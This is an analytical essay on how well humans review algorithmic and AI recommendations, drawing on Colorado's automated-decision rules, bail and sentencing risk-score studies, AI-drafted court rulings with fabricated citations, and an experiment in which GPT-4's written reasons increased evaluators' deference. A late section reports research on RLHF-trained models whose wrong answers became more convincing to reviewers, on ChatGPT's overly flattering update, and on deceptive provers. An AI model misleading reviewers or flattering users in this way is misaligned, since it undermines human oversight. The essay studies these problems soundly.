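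Setting conditions for the reviewer also does not settle whether an algorithm should be used at all. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation document on human review under data protection law, expressly sets that question aside, whereas Green would have an agency answer it first. The document does caution that algorithms become less appropriate the more a responsible decision relies on human insight, experience or intuition. It also notes that people do not always decide better or more transparently than machines.

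### Colorado's presumption about a score someone has seen

Colorado's law on automated decisions, SB 26-189, makes companies produce evidence of their reviews. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI act that never came into operation. The law covers decisions in areas such as jobs, housing, lending, insurance and healthcare, and unlike California's rules, it has no exemption for small companies. Its main duties apply when a tool "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a negligible factor and affects the outcome.

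An outsider can rarely tell whether a score affected a recruiter's decision. A recruiter who rejected a low-scoring candidate may have followed the score, or may have read the application and reached the same view. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed that the state presume an output influenced a decision if it concerned the person, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision was consistent with it. The company could offer evidence to the contrary.

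The department asked for comments on two versions. The stricter one treated an output as negligible only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". A company could rebut the presumption by, for example, showing that the decision-maker had recorded an independent judgement before seeing the output. The more lenient one treated an output as negligible if it was not a substantial factor, and a company could rely on an independent review of other substantial information. The department chose the more lenient version for its October draft, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby.

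The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. The state presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". To rebut this, an employer can offer evidence that the person who decided:

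- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the tool's output
- had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so
- had the authority to conduct this review
- had the necessary expertise in the subject.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate, and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because she saw the scores while deciding, but she can probably rebut it with evidence of her review. She cannot rebut it if she simply hires the top name on a ranked list.

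Crenshaw objected that the October draft confused correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who agrees with the tool for her own reasons falls under the presumption, so in Crenshaw's view the state penalises accuracy and discourages companies from paying for human review. Crenshaw is right that agreement alone doesn't show that the score mattered. But it doesn't show that the review was independent either, and the employer is far better placed than a rejected applicant to keep a record of what the reviewer did. "Penalises" is also too strong, because the presumption decides whether the employer has to meet the law's duties of disclosure and review, not whether it discriminated against anybody.

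The objection is stronger on incentives. If a decision that contradicts the tool is helpful evidence, employers may ask their recruiters to document only the decisions that agree with it. This reverses the paperwork in the clerk's office. If each acceptance takes 12 minutes of writing and a rejection takes none, the conscientious clerk's threshold for rejecting a recommendation drops from a 50% chance that it is wrong to a 30% chance, and she starts rejecting recommendations that she thinks are probably right. An employer can avoid this by keeping the same record of every review.

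Britain's test of meaningful human involvement concerns the person's influence on the decision, whereas Colorado's concerns the machine's.

| | UK | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| When the rules on automated decisions apply | No person was meaningfully involved in the decision | The tool's output materially influenced the decision |
| What an employer needs to show to fall outside them | A person had real influence before the decision took effect, with authority, discretion and competence to change it | The output was a negligible factor, for instance because someone with time, authority and expertise independently reviewed other substantial information |
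| A manager rejects low scorers after a glance | Rules apply | Rules apply |
| A recruiter reads everything and weighs the score heavily | Rules do not apply | Rules probably apply |

The last row follows from the two definitions, since a person and a machine can both have a real influence on the same decision. The recruiter in the ICO's example considers the tool's recommendations along with everything else. In Britain, that is enough to take the decision outside the rules. For the same result in Colorado, the employer would also have to show that the score played little part, which may be hard if it bought the tool to inform her judgement.

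When Colorado's rules do apply, a rejected candidate must receive an explanation within 30 days. The August draft of the rules, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), required the explanation to describe the roles of the tool and any human reviewer, and the principal reasons for the decision. Citing the company's "internal standards or policies" would be too vague. If a score was among the principal reasons, the company would have to disclose the score. A company that could not accurately explain why the tool had influenced the decision would be in breach, so a plausible reason made up afterwards would not be enough.

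The applicant would still struggle to judge the quality of the review. One of the draft's sample letters, about a scholarship, tells the student that "a human reviewer verified the outcome of the decision". The sentence would read the same whether the verification took an hour or a second. As with insurance appeals, the student has to ask for a new human review to get one. According to Staney, the company must finish that review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it. But the statute grants this right only as far as is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules specify when a company may decline.

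Nobody has yet tested the presumption in a dispute. The rules were not final in early December 2026, and in a challenge by the AI company xAI, a court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, doubts that many hiring teams could now prove their reviews are real, because they have recorded how fast recruiters work but not how they decide.

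Those records of speed may matter because the adopted rules make review time part of the evidence, though they set no minimum. An employer whose recruiter handled 1,000 applications in ten hours would have to argue that 36 seconds was reasonably enough for each.

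## Judges with risk scores and AI-drafted text

A judge deciding on bail is free to ignore a computer's recommendation, hears from lawyers on both sides, and has evidence that the computer never used. Few recruiters or job-centre clerks are so well placed to disagree. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that tested how a risk score affects such a judge's decisions. The researchers believe it was the first trial of its kind in real courts.

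### A bail score shown in half the cases

Soon after someone is arrested in Dane County, a court commissioner decides how they will await trial. Most of the research papers call this judicial officer a judge. The commissioner can require a signature bond, which is only a signed promise to return to court, or cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates, on scales of one to six, the risk that a defendant will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime. It also flags a high risk of violent crime. The scores are based on the defendant's age and nine facts about their criminal history, not on race or gender. A second formula combines the scores with local policies and resources to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

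The researchers randomised cases rather than judges. A court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff gave the judge a printout only in even-numbered cases. It showed the scores, the recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. Prosecutors couldn't see the upcoming numbers, so they couldn't steer a case into either group. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family or record.

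Staff calculated the scores for every case, including those in which the judge never saw them, so the researchers could measure how often the judge disagreed with the formula without seeing its scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The percentages below come from their counts.

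| | Recommendation not shown (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| of which: signature bond instead of cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| of which: cash bail instead of signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge imposed cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge overrode the formula's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the judge saw it, about five times the rate among the Spanish police officers who used VioGén. When the formula recommended cash bail in these cases, the judge gave a signature bond anyway nearly half the time. Harvard Gazette's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reported that the judge "rejected" the recommendation in 30% of cases, but that is the rate for cases in which the judge hadn't seen it.

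The override rate is easier to interpret alongside the comparison group, in which the judge decided without advice. The printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, or about one case in 18, so the judge mostly decided as they would have without it. That is good evidence against rubber-stamping, but according to the Gazette, one judge held all the hearings in this analysis, and others may have deferred more.

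### Errors that nobody can observe

To test whether the printout improved decisions, the researchers counted two kinds of mistakes. A judge could give a signature bond to someone who then commits a new crime, or impose cash bail on someone who would not have committed one if given a signature bond.

Arrest records can show that a judge released someone who offended again, but not that a judge imposed bail on someone who didn't need it. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe how the person would have behaved on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes they see. Recruiters have the same problem, since they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed. The problem probably also affects what judges learn from experience, as they may hear about the first kind of mistake but not the second.

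Because of the randomisation, odd- and even-numbered cases should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of these people gets either a signature bond or unnecessary cash bail. So if the share of all arrestees who get a signature bond and stay out of trouble is one percentage point higher with the printout, the share who get unnecessary bail must be one point lower. The researchers can still calculate the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how many people got it in either group.

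In the preliminary counts that Imai and colleagues published, 52.4% of arrestees received a signature bond and committed no new crime without the printout, compared with 53.1% with it, so unnecessary bail fell by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. The two kinds of mistake together fell by about 1.7 points, but with so few cases the margin of error is roughly seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used slightly updated data and a more elaborate method, and also found no significant improvement. They describe their estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could easily have missed a benefit or harm of a few points.

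The method assumes that the printout affects arrestees only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told arrestees their scores and this frightened some of them into behaving well.

The researchers also examined what would have happened if the court had simply followed the formula. No group in the trial did this, so the relevant outcome is missing for people whom the formula recommended for a signature bond but the judge gave cash bail. The researchers calculated the best and worst results the formula could have achieved, given the data they had. Even the best result involved more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. They found the same when they gave the formula's inputs to Llama 3, a language model from 2024, and asked it to decide.

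Whether the judge did better overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. In the version published in 2025, Ben-Michael and colleagues find that the data clearly favour the judge over the formula only if one unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and they don't favour the formula at any ratio the researchers tried. James Greiner, one of the researchers, told the Gazette that the formula seemed to have been set too harshly, which the team thought recalibration could fix.

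### When an override corrects an error

In a choice between two options, every override either corrects an error or creates one. If e is the machine's error rate, r is the override rate, and p is the share of overrides that are right, then

Final error rate = e + r(1 − 2p)

Overriding a formula reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a formula is wrong in 30% of cases and three judges each override it in 25% of cases. If 60% of the first judge's overrides are right, the final error rate is 25%. If 40% of the second judge's are right, it is 35%. The third judge picks cases to override at random, so only 30% of those overrides would be right and the error rate would rise to 40%.

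The Dane County judge probably did some good by departing from the formula, because this spared people unnecessary bail. But the judge departed from it in much the same way without seeing the printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no clear effect of the printout on how well the judge chose which recommendations to reject. The judge was making independent decisions, which are valuable in themselves, rather than finding faults in the formula's recommendations.

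*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, from a larger set of cases. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored five out of six for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the printout and 58% without it. But this shift had no detectable effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. About 28% of people committed a new crime in one group and 27% in the other.

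Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations but stress that neither is certain. First, the PSA may not have predicted risk well in Dane County. People with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Second, cash bail may have made little difference, because the researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would behave badly on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, many of the decisions that the earlier analysis counts as correct achieved very little, such as imposing cash bail on someone who would behave badly either way.

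The county didn't wait for these results. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, a memo by one of its managers (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), it planned to print the scores for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. The final report appeared four years later, so Dane County didn't meet Green's demand for evidence before adoption, though it came closer than most governments do.

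### Why Virginia's judges disagreed

Judges may also reject a correct prediction because they have other goals. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep those with low scores out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores fell just above or below the cutoff for recommending an alternative to incarceration. These defendants are nearly alike, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those who just qualified were six percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

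The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to incarceration got one. The overall incarceration rate stayed the same because longer sentences for people with high scores offset shorter ones for people with low scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

The judges were often lenient towards young defendants with high scores. Judges have traditionally seen youth as a reason for mercy, because they regard young people as less culpable, although it counts towards prison in a formula that only predicts reoffending, since it is one of the strongest predictors of crime. The scores still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration relative to older defendants by four percentage points, compared with 15 points in a simulation in which judges always followed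 the recommendations. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) call the judges' departures "suggestive of alternative objectives" and estimate that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

These departures are failures to use the score properly only if sentencing is solely about preventing crime. But other departures are harder to defend. In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. An override rate doesn't distinguish mercy for a 19-year-old from racial favouritism, so an auditor would also need to look at who benefits from the overrides, and ideally at the judges' reasons.

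Some judges barely look at risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a single researcher's study based on interviews with 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the state's sentencing tool, which some called "useless" or "a waste of time". Ignoring the tool protects these judges from automation bias, but it also means they don't scrutinize it. A review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that researchers still know little about how judges respond to AI advice.

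### Two rulings withdrawn

A judge who is given a risk score still has to work out and write the reasons for a ruling. An AI-drafted ruling already includes reasons, so the judge may start from an argument that no one at the court has thought through.

In 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had prepared with AI. In New Jersey, a law school intern working for Judge Julien Neals used ChatGPT for research in a securities lawsuit. In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order. MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, reported that Neals's ruling contained quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited, attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. It also reported that Wingate's order named people who were not parties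 to the case, misquoted a statute, and referred to declarations by four people who had no connection to the case.

Both judges explained themselves in letters after an inquiry by Senator Chuck Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) quotes Neals as saying that a draft "was released in error – human error". Both said that the rulings had not gone through their chambers' usual review. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had nevertheless signed them, so, as with Cigna's medical directors, a signature did not show that anyone had checked the decision.

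Neals already had a policy against generative AI and Wingate's office had no rules on it, but both judges withdrew a ruling. Afterwards Neals put his ban in writing and added several levels of review, according to Particle.news' *Judges Acknowledge AI-Driven Errors in Court Orders After Grassley Inquiry*. Wingate replaced his order and told Grassley that he too had improved his review process. A written ban makes the rule clearer to interns, but it doesn't help a judge recognise AI text from an intern who ignores it. More levels of review will help only if staff can't bypass them. The two incidents provide almost no evidence of how well judges detect AI errors, because the usual reviewers never had the chance to check for them.

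The litigants caught the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. A lawyer who has worked on a case for months will notice an unfamiliar witness almost immediately, and has a client paying them to find any weakness in the ruling. But the courts can't count on litigants to check every ruling, because many people have no lawyer and the winning side has little reason to point out a mistake in its favour.

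### Fake cases and misread cases

Judges also have to check AI-written text that other people submit. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a database of court decisions about AI-invented material, mostly fake citations in filings. It held 116 cases in May 2025 (Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*) and 1,522 a year later. By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal software. It had grown by about five cases a day since the end of May 2026.

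These figures include only what courts noticed and wrote about. They don't measure the share of filings that contain invented material, or whether AI has increased the number of filings that judges must read. Part of the growth may come from judges and opposing lawyers looking harder for invented material. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, whom Willison quotes, found that people without lawyers accounted for most of the American cases, and noted that many of them depend on free or cheap AI tools because they can't afford legal help.

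An invented case is one of the quickest errors to find. The table shows roughly how long different checks might take for a ruling or filing that cites 30 cases. The times are assumptions, but the differences between them would be large under any plausible assumptions.

| Error | What the checker has to do | Time for 30 citations |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up each citation | 30 minutes, or seconds with software |
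| The case exists but the quotation is false | Search each case for the quoted words | 1 hour |
| The case is real but doesn't support the argument | Read the relevant parts of each case | 10 hours |
| The text leaves out an important fact or an opposing case | Read the whole file and research the law independently | Days |

A clerk with no legal training could do the first check, and Charlotin has built software that does it. The last check requires someone with the skill and time to write the ruling without AI. An omission is particularly hard to find because every sentence in the text may be true.

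The database suggests that courts mostly catch the errors that are easy to check. Its 50 newest entries at the end of May 2026 covered decisions from 19 to 29 May. Charlotin recorded fabricated material or a false quotation in 47 of them. Misrepresented law appeared in just over half of the 50, but it was the sole problem in only one. An invented case may alert the judge, who then reads the rest of the filing more closely and finds the misreadings too. Filings with only real citations would attract less suspicion, and misreadings that judges missed would not appear in the database. This explanation seems more likely than the alternative, that AI systems rarely misread a real case without also inventing something.

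Better AI could make some errors harder to catch. Many legal research tools now retrieve real documents before writing an answer, which should reduce the number of invented cases but doesn't guarantee that the answer describes the documents correctly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, though newer ones may do much better. If tools stop inventing cases before they stop misdescribing real ones, judges could lose a warning sign that now prompts them to look more closely.

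### What courts now require

Court rules have so far concentrated on the easiest checks. UNC Law Library describes a 2026 change to one US state's court rules under which filings must include verification that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". This is a sensible minimum, because it puts the work on the person who chose to use the citation, and a false assurance is easy to expose. Read strictly, "accurately cited" might also rule out citing a real case that doesn't support the argument. But the requirement doesn't cover facts or opposing cases that the filing leaves out, which the other side will have to find.

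Individual courts add requirements after something goes wrong. In May 2026 a federal court in Missouri ordered a woman representing herself to attach a certification to every future filing. A court in Tulsa fined a lawyer, referred the matter to the bar, and ordered an audit of the firm's knowledge base. These penalties may make people more careful about what they submit, but a person without a lawyer may still be unable to judge whether an AI-written argument is sound.

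Rules for filers also do little about errors that a court makes itself or fails to notice. In *H. C. v. Contreras*, a California appeal court reversed a judgment in May 2026 and sent the case back. Charlotin's database entry lists one fabricated case and one misrepresented legal rule, and marks AI use by both a lawyer and the judge as implied rather than established. If a judge copies a fake case from a filing into a ruling, the next lawyer to find it has more reason to trust it, because a court has cited it.

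Judges relied on drafts by clerks long before AI. A clerk who has read the file can answer questions about it and explain why the draft leaves something out. But if the clerk has only edited an AI system's text, the judge may get plausible answers from someone who doesn't know the file. So a judge needs to know which parts of a draft came from AI and what the clerk checked personally. Neals's intern used ChatGPT without permission and didn't tell him.

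The Dane County and Virginia studies both tested risk scores, so they can't show how well judges would review AI drafts. A court could test this with the Dane County design by having clerks use AI for drafts only in even-numbered cases. It would then have to compare the two groups of rulings for misread cases and missing facts as well as fake citations. Finding those errors would take someone ten hours, or days.

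## Expert evaluators shown the AI's written reasons

The printout in Dane County gave the judge scores and a recommendation, but no argument for following them. A language model can write an argument for every recommendation it makes. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment on how such arguments affect the people who decide. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions about 48 ideas for improving health. They worked without AI, with an AI's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and written reasons for it.

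The researchers have since revised the paper at least twice. In all versions, adding reasons made people follow the AI more, but they did no better than people who saw only its recommendation. The versions differ on whether people who saw reasons did better than people with no AI.

### Two and a half minutes per application

MIT Solve, an organisation at MIT that supports social ventures, received 531 applications for its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge. Its staff usually screen out about half of all applications before outside judges see them, but they no longer had enough time for this work. Screeners apply five criteria in order and reject an application at the first one it fails. Solve treats three criteria as factual: whether the venture has at least a prototype, whether it addresses the challenge question, and whether it uses technology. The other two require judgement about whether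 the application is complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

The researchers picked 48 applications at random and had OpenAI's GPT-4 assess each one on every criterion. The model wrote a rationale of around 200 words and gave a percentage chance that the application met the criterion. The researchers set the pass mark at 75%, partly because Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the applications. At that mark, the model recommended rejecting 28 of the 48.

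Of the study's 228 evaluators, 72 were Solve staff, judges and affiliates, and the other 156 were mostly business students and recent graduates. Press coverage has described all 228 as experienced. Each person screened 10 to 30 applications in two of the three conditions, with the full application available and a 2.5-minute countdown on screen.

The table shows how often their decisions matched the AI's recommendation. The last two rows come from the regression estimates in the 2024 version.

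| AI's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

Most of the change in agreement came from the recommendation itself. The 2025 abstract reports that AI made people "19% more likely" to align with it, which probably refers to the 19-point rise from 54% to 73%. Reasons made a clear difference only when the AI rejected an application on a matter of judgement, raising agreement by another 12 points. Experts and students responded similarly.

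Without AI, people rejected only about a quarter of those applications. Screeners told the researchers that they tend to give an application the benefit of the doubt if they can't see a clear ground for rejecting it, but a paragraph of reasons from the AI gives them one.

### When the AI was wrong

The researchers measured the quality of decisions by comparing them with outside experts' ratings of the same applications. A "wrong" recommendation is therefore one those experts disagreed with, regardless of whether the venture later succeeded.

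Charles Ayoubi, one of the researchers, gave the override rates in ESSEC Knowledge's podcast *The Human-AI Oversight Paradox*. When the AI recommended rejecting an application that the experts rated highly, reviewers who saw only the recommendation overrode it 80% of the time. Those who also saw the AI's reasons overrode it 40% of the time.

That result probably rests on very few applications. Showing people the AI's reasons raised agreement with its 28 rejections by only about five percentage points overall. If overrides of the wrong rejections fell by 40 points, few of the 28 can have been wrong, perhaps three or four, unless the reasons also made people override correct rejections more often. Dozens of people judged each application, so the estimate of how they reacted to these particular reasons is fairly solid. It is much less certain that people would react the same way to another AI's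 reasons for rejecting other good ideas.

A manager watching the override rate across all applications would have missed the problem. That rate fell from 27% to 25% when reasons were added, but the overrides that mattered most fell by half.

The versions of the paper differ on how well people chose overall. In the 2024 version, people who saw only the recommendation picked better applications than either of the other groups. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, reported that both AI groups did better than the unaided one and that reasons brought no further improvement. The newest version is closer to the 2024 one. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes it as finding that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. Okoone's *AI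 explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the same version, adds that reasons led people to pass fewer weak applications but reject "substantially" more strong ones.

This trade-off is bad for Solve because an outside judge will probably spot a weak application at the next stage, but nobody looks again at a strong one that has been rejected. The researchers think the same push towards caution could be useful in fraud detection or quality control, where a rejection usually leads to a closer look.

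### A reason in place of a search

Reading a 200-word rationale takes about 50 seconds at a normal pace, a third of the time available for each application. Reading one for each of the five criteria would take over four minutes. But people took about as long to decide in every condition, so any time they spent on the AI's reasons probably reduced the time they spent on the application.

The reasons also gave evaluators an answer about whether something was wrong with the application, which they would otherwise have had to investigate. According to the newest version, as Wright quotes it, narratives work by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

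Mouse clicks, recorded for most of the participants, give the explanation some support. When the AI rejected an application on a matter of judgement and gave no reasons, people who clicked around more were more likely to reject it too. Lane and colleagues suggest that these people were looking for the fault the AI had identified, and that the group given written reasons didn't need to search for it. But clicks are a poor measure of thought, and someone who has already decided may click around just to find support for the decision.

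Eye tracking gives more direct evidence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used it to test AI advice on hospital shift plans, with and without explanations. When explanations were shown, participants looked more at them and less at the plan they were judging. They didn't accept more of the advice, though, and three never noticed the explanations.

Even when an AI gives no reasons, its answer can change whether people think they know enough to decide. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was wrong. With AI available, hardly anyone declined to answer, and participants were right about a third as often as people without AI and nearly twice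 as confident. This matters for review because saying "I don't know" is how reviewers pass difficult cases to somebody with more time or skill. Paying people for accuracy and penalising mistakes made them follow the AI less, though they still declined far less often than people without AI. Some of this behaviour is therefore a choice about effort that an employer could influence.

The Solve experiment used only one time limit, so it can't show how much of the effect would remain if people had 20 minutes per application.

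### How widely this applies

Explanations had a similar effect well before chatbots. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes a 2021 study by the University of Washington and Microsoft that found explanations could make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that written explanations somewhat increased reliance on an AI's predictions but did not substantially change accuracy, however persuasive the researchers made them.

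*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that showing an explanation made no reliable difference to how well people and AI performed together. This result is an average across many kinds of explanation and task, so some explanations may have improved performance and others worsened it.

Evidence that reasons make people worse at catching errors is less consistent. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) discusses two versions of a paper by Cohen and colleagues. People caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated probability of being right. The first version presented this as a "Persuasion Paradox". The August 2026 revision keeps both figures but reports that the differences between the four kinds of support fell just short of statistical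 significance (p = 0.055) and concludes that no single approach works everywhere. A gap that large would matter a great deal if it were real, so it deserves a bigger experiment.

Expertise helps in some fields. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) reports that non-experts diagnosing skin cancer deferred to AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians were more likely to catch its errors. Solve's experts had no such advantage over the students. This may be because a clinician can compare the AI's answer with the patient's skin and has learned from earlier diagnoses that turned out right or wrong. Someone who screens start-ups rarely finds out what became of the ones they rejected.

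Boussioux gives a slightly different account in the Foster School of Business' *AI in the Driver's Seat?*. He says experts did examine the AI's suggestions more critically, but that this mostly led them to agree with it and meant the AI saved no time.

### Reasons that make an error cheap to see

Reasons can do two things to a busy reviewer. They can make a check quicker, and they can make it seem less necessary. If she is careful with her time, she will check a recommendation only when

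q × H > t

where q is her estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, t is the time a check takes, and H is 30 minutes, as for the conscientious clerk. The figures below are invented and assume that a check always finds the error.

| What she sees | Her estimate that the AI is wrong | Time a check is worth to her | Time a check takes | Does she check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 10% | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
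| Recommendation with a plausible paragraph | 5% | 1.5 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| Recommendation with a paragraph that cites a line in the file | 5% | 1.5 minutes | 20 seconds | Yes |

Both paragraphs make her less suspicious, but only the second gives her an easy way to check whether the AI's answer is right. A good language model can write fluently in support of both right and wrong answers, so a well-written paragraph is not a good reason for her to trust the answer.

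Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this trade-off in five studies with 731 people. Participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking the AI's answer much easier than solving a hard maze alone, and when they could earn more by being right. The researchers suggested that many earlier experiments found no benefit because their explanations hadn't made checking any easier.

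*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same idea. They argue that an explanation is useful only insofar as it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that most real decisions can't be easily verified, whatever explanation the AI gives. For example, anyone can check a path through a maze by tracing it, but nothing in a bail file can prove that a defendant will return to court.

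The Solve results broadly fit this account. Reasons did not increase deference on factual criteria, which a screener can check against the application. For example, a screener can test a claim that the venture has no prototype by reading the description of the product. Reasons did increase deference on whether an idea deserves an outside reviewer's time, which a screener can't look up. When the AI rejected an application on a factual criterion and gave its reasons, people who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it. But on average, reasons did not significantly change how often people went along with factual rejections, so most people may not have checked the reasons against the application, even though they could.

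A reason that cites its evidence can still mislead. The AI might correctly quote the founders' plan to build a device next year but leave out the next page, where they report a trial of an earlier version. A reviewer who looks up the quoted line can catch an invented quotation but not an omission, as with citations in court filings.

### Training models to win approval

Developers train language models partly by having human raters compare answers and making the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Raters who are short of time may reward answers that look right, so this training could teach a model to write plausible paragraphs that stop reviewers from checking.

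*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported that after models were trained for human approval, their wrong answers became more convincing to people checking them under a time limit, although the models had not become better at the tasks. This finding is now less certain, because critics who reviewed the study's code in 2025 reported serious bugs in the training set-up, and the effect did not appear when they corrected and reran one of the experiments.

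An example from outside the laboratory supports the more general worry that people can approve of inaccurate answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal had probably contributed. Flattery differs from arguing well for a false answer, but it also earns approval that the answer doesn't deserve.

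Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to maths problems that a weaker model could verify. People with limited time also became better at judging whether these solutions were correct. The researchers trained a deceptive version too, and people became worse at judging its solutions. So the method helps if the model isn't deceptive, but a reviewer may not be able to tell whether it is.

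### Deciding before seeing the advice

In interviews after the experiment, several Solve screeners suggested forming their own view before seeing the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had already tested this idea on a nutrition task with 199 participants. Some participants made a decision first and could revise it after seeing the AI's advice. Others had to wait for the advice, or click to request it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing a recommendation and an explanation straight away. The benefit was greatest for people who enjoy mental effort. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most.

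Deciding first can also make people stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also asked for a second opinion less often when they disagreed with it. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer who sticks to her first answer is right 80% of the time, she makes twice as many errors as she would by accepting the AI's answers. Whether deciding first helps therefore depends on how accurate the reviewer is compared with the AI, and an organisation needs to measure this before it adopts the procedure.

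The radiologists took no longer when they had to answer before seeing the AI's output, but they were going to read every X-ray anyway. An organisation that bought AI to avoid reading every case would lose that saving if its reviewers had to answer first. Solve normally has two people screen each application independently. At the pace of the experiment, having both decide first on all 531 applications would take about 44 hours, which is manageable.

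With a queue as long as Cigna's, an organisation could instead hide the AI's advice from doctors in a random 5% of cases. Reviewing 5% of the 300,000 denials at five minutes each would take 1,250 hours. This would show how often doctors reach the AI's answer without seeing it, but it wouldn't protect the patients in the other 95% of cases.

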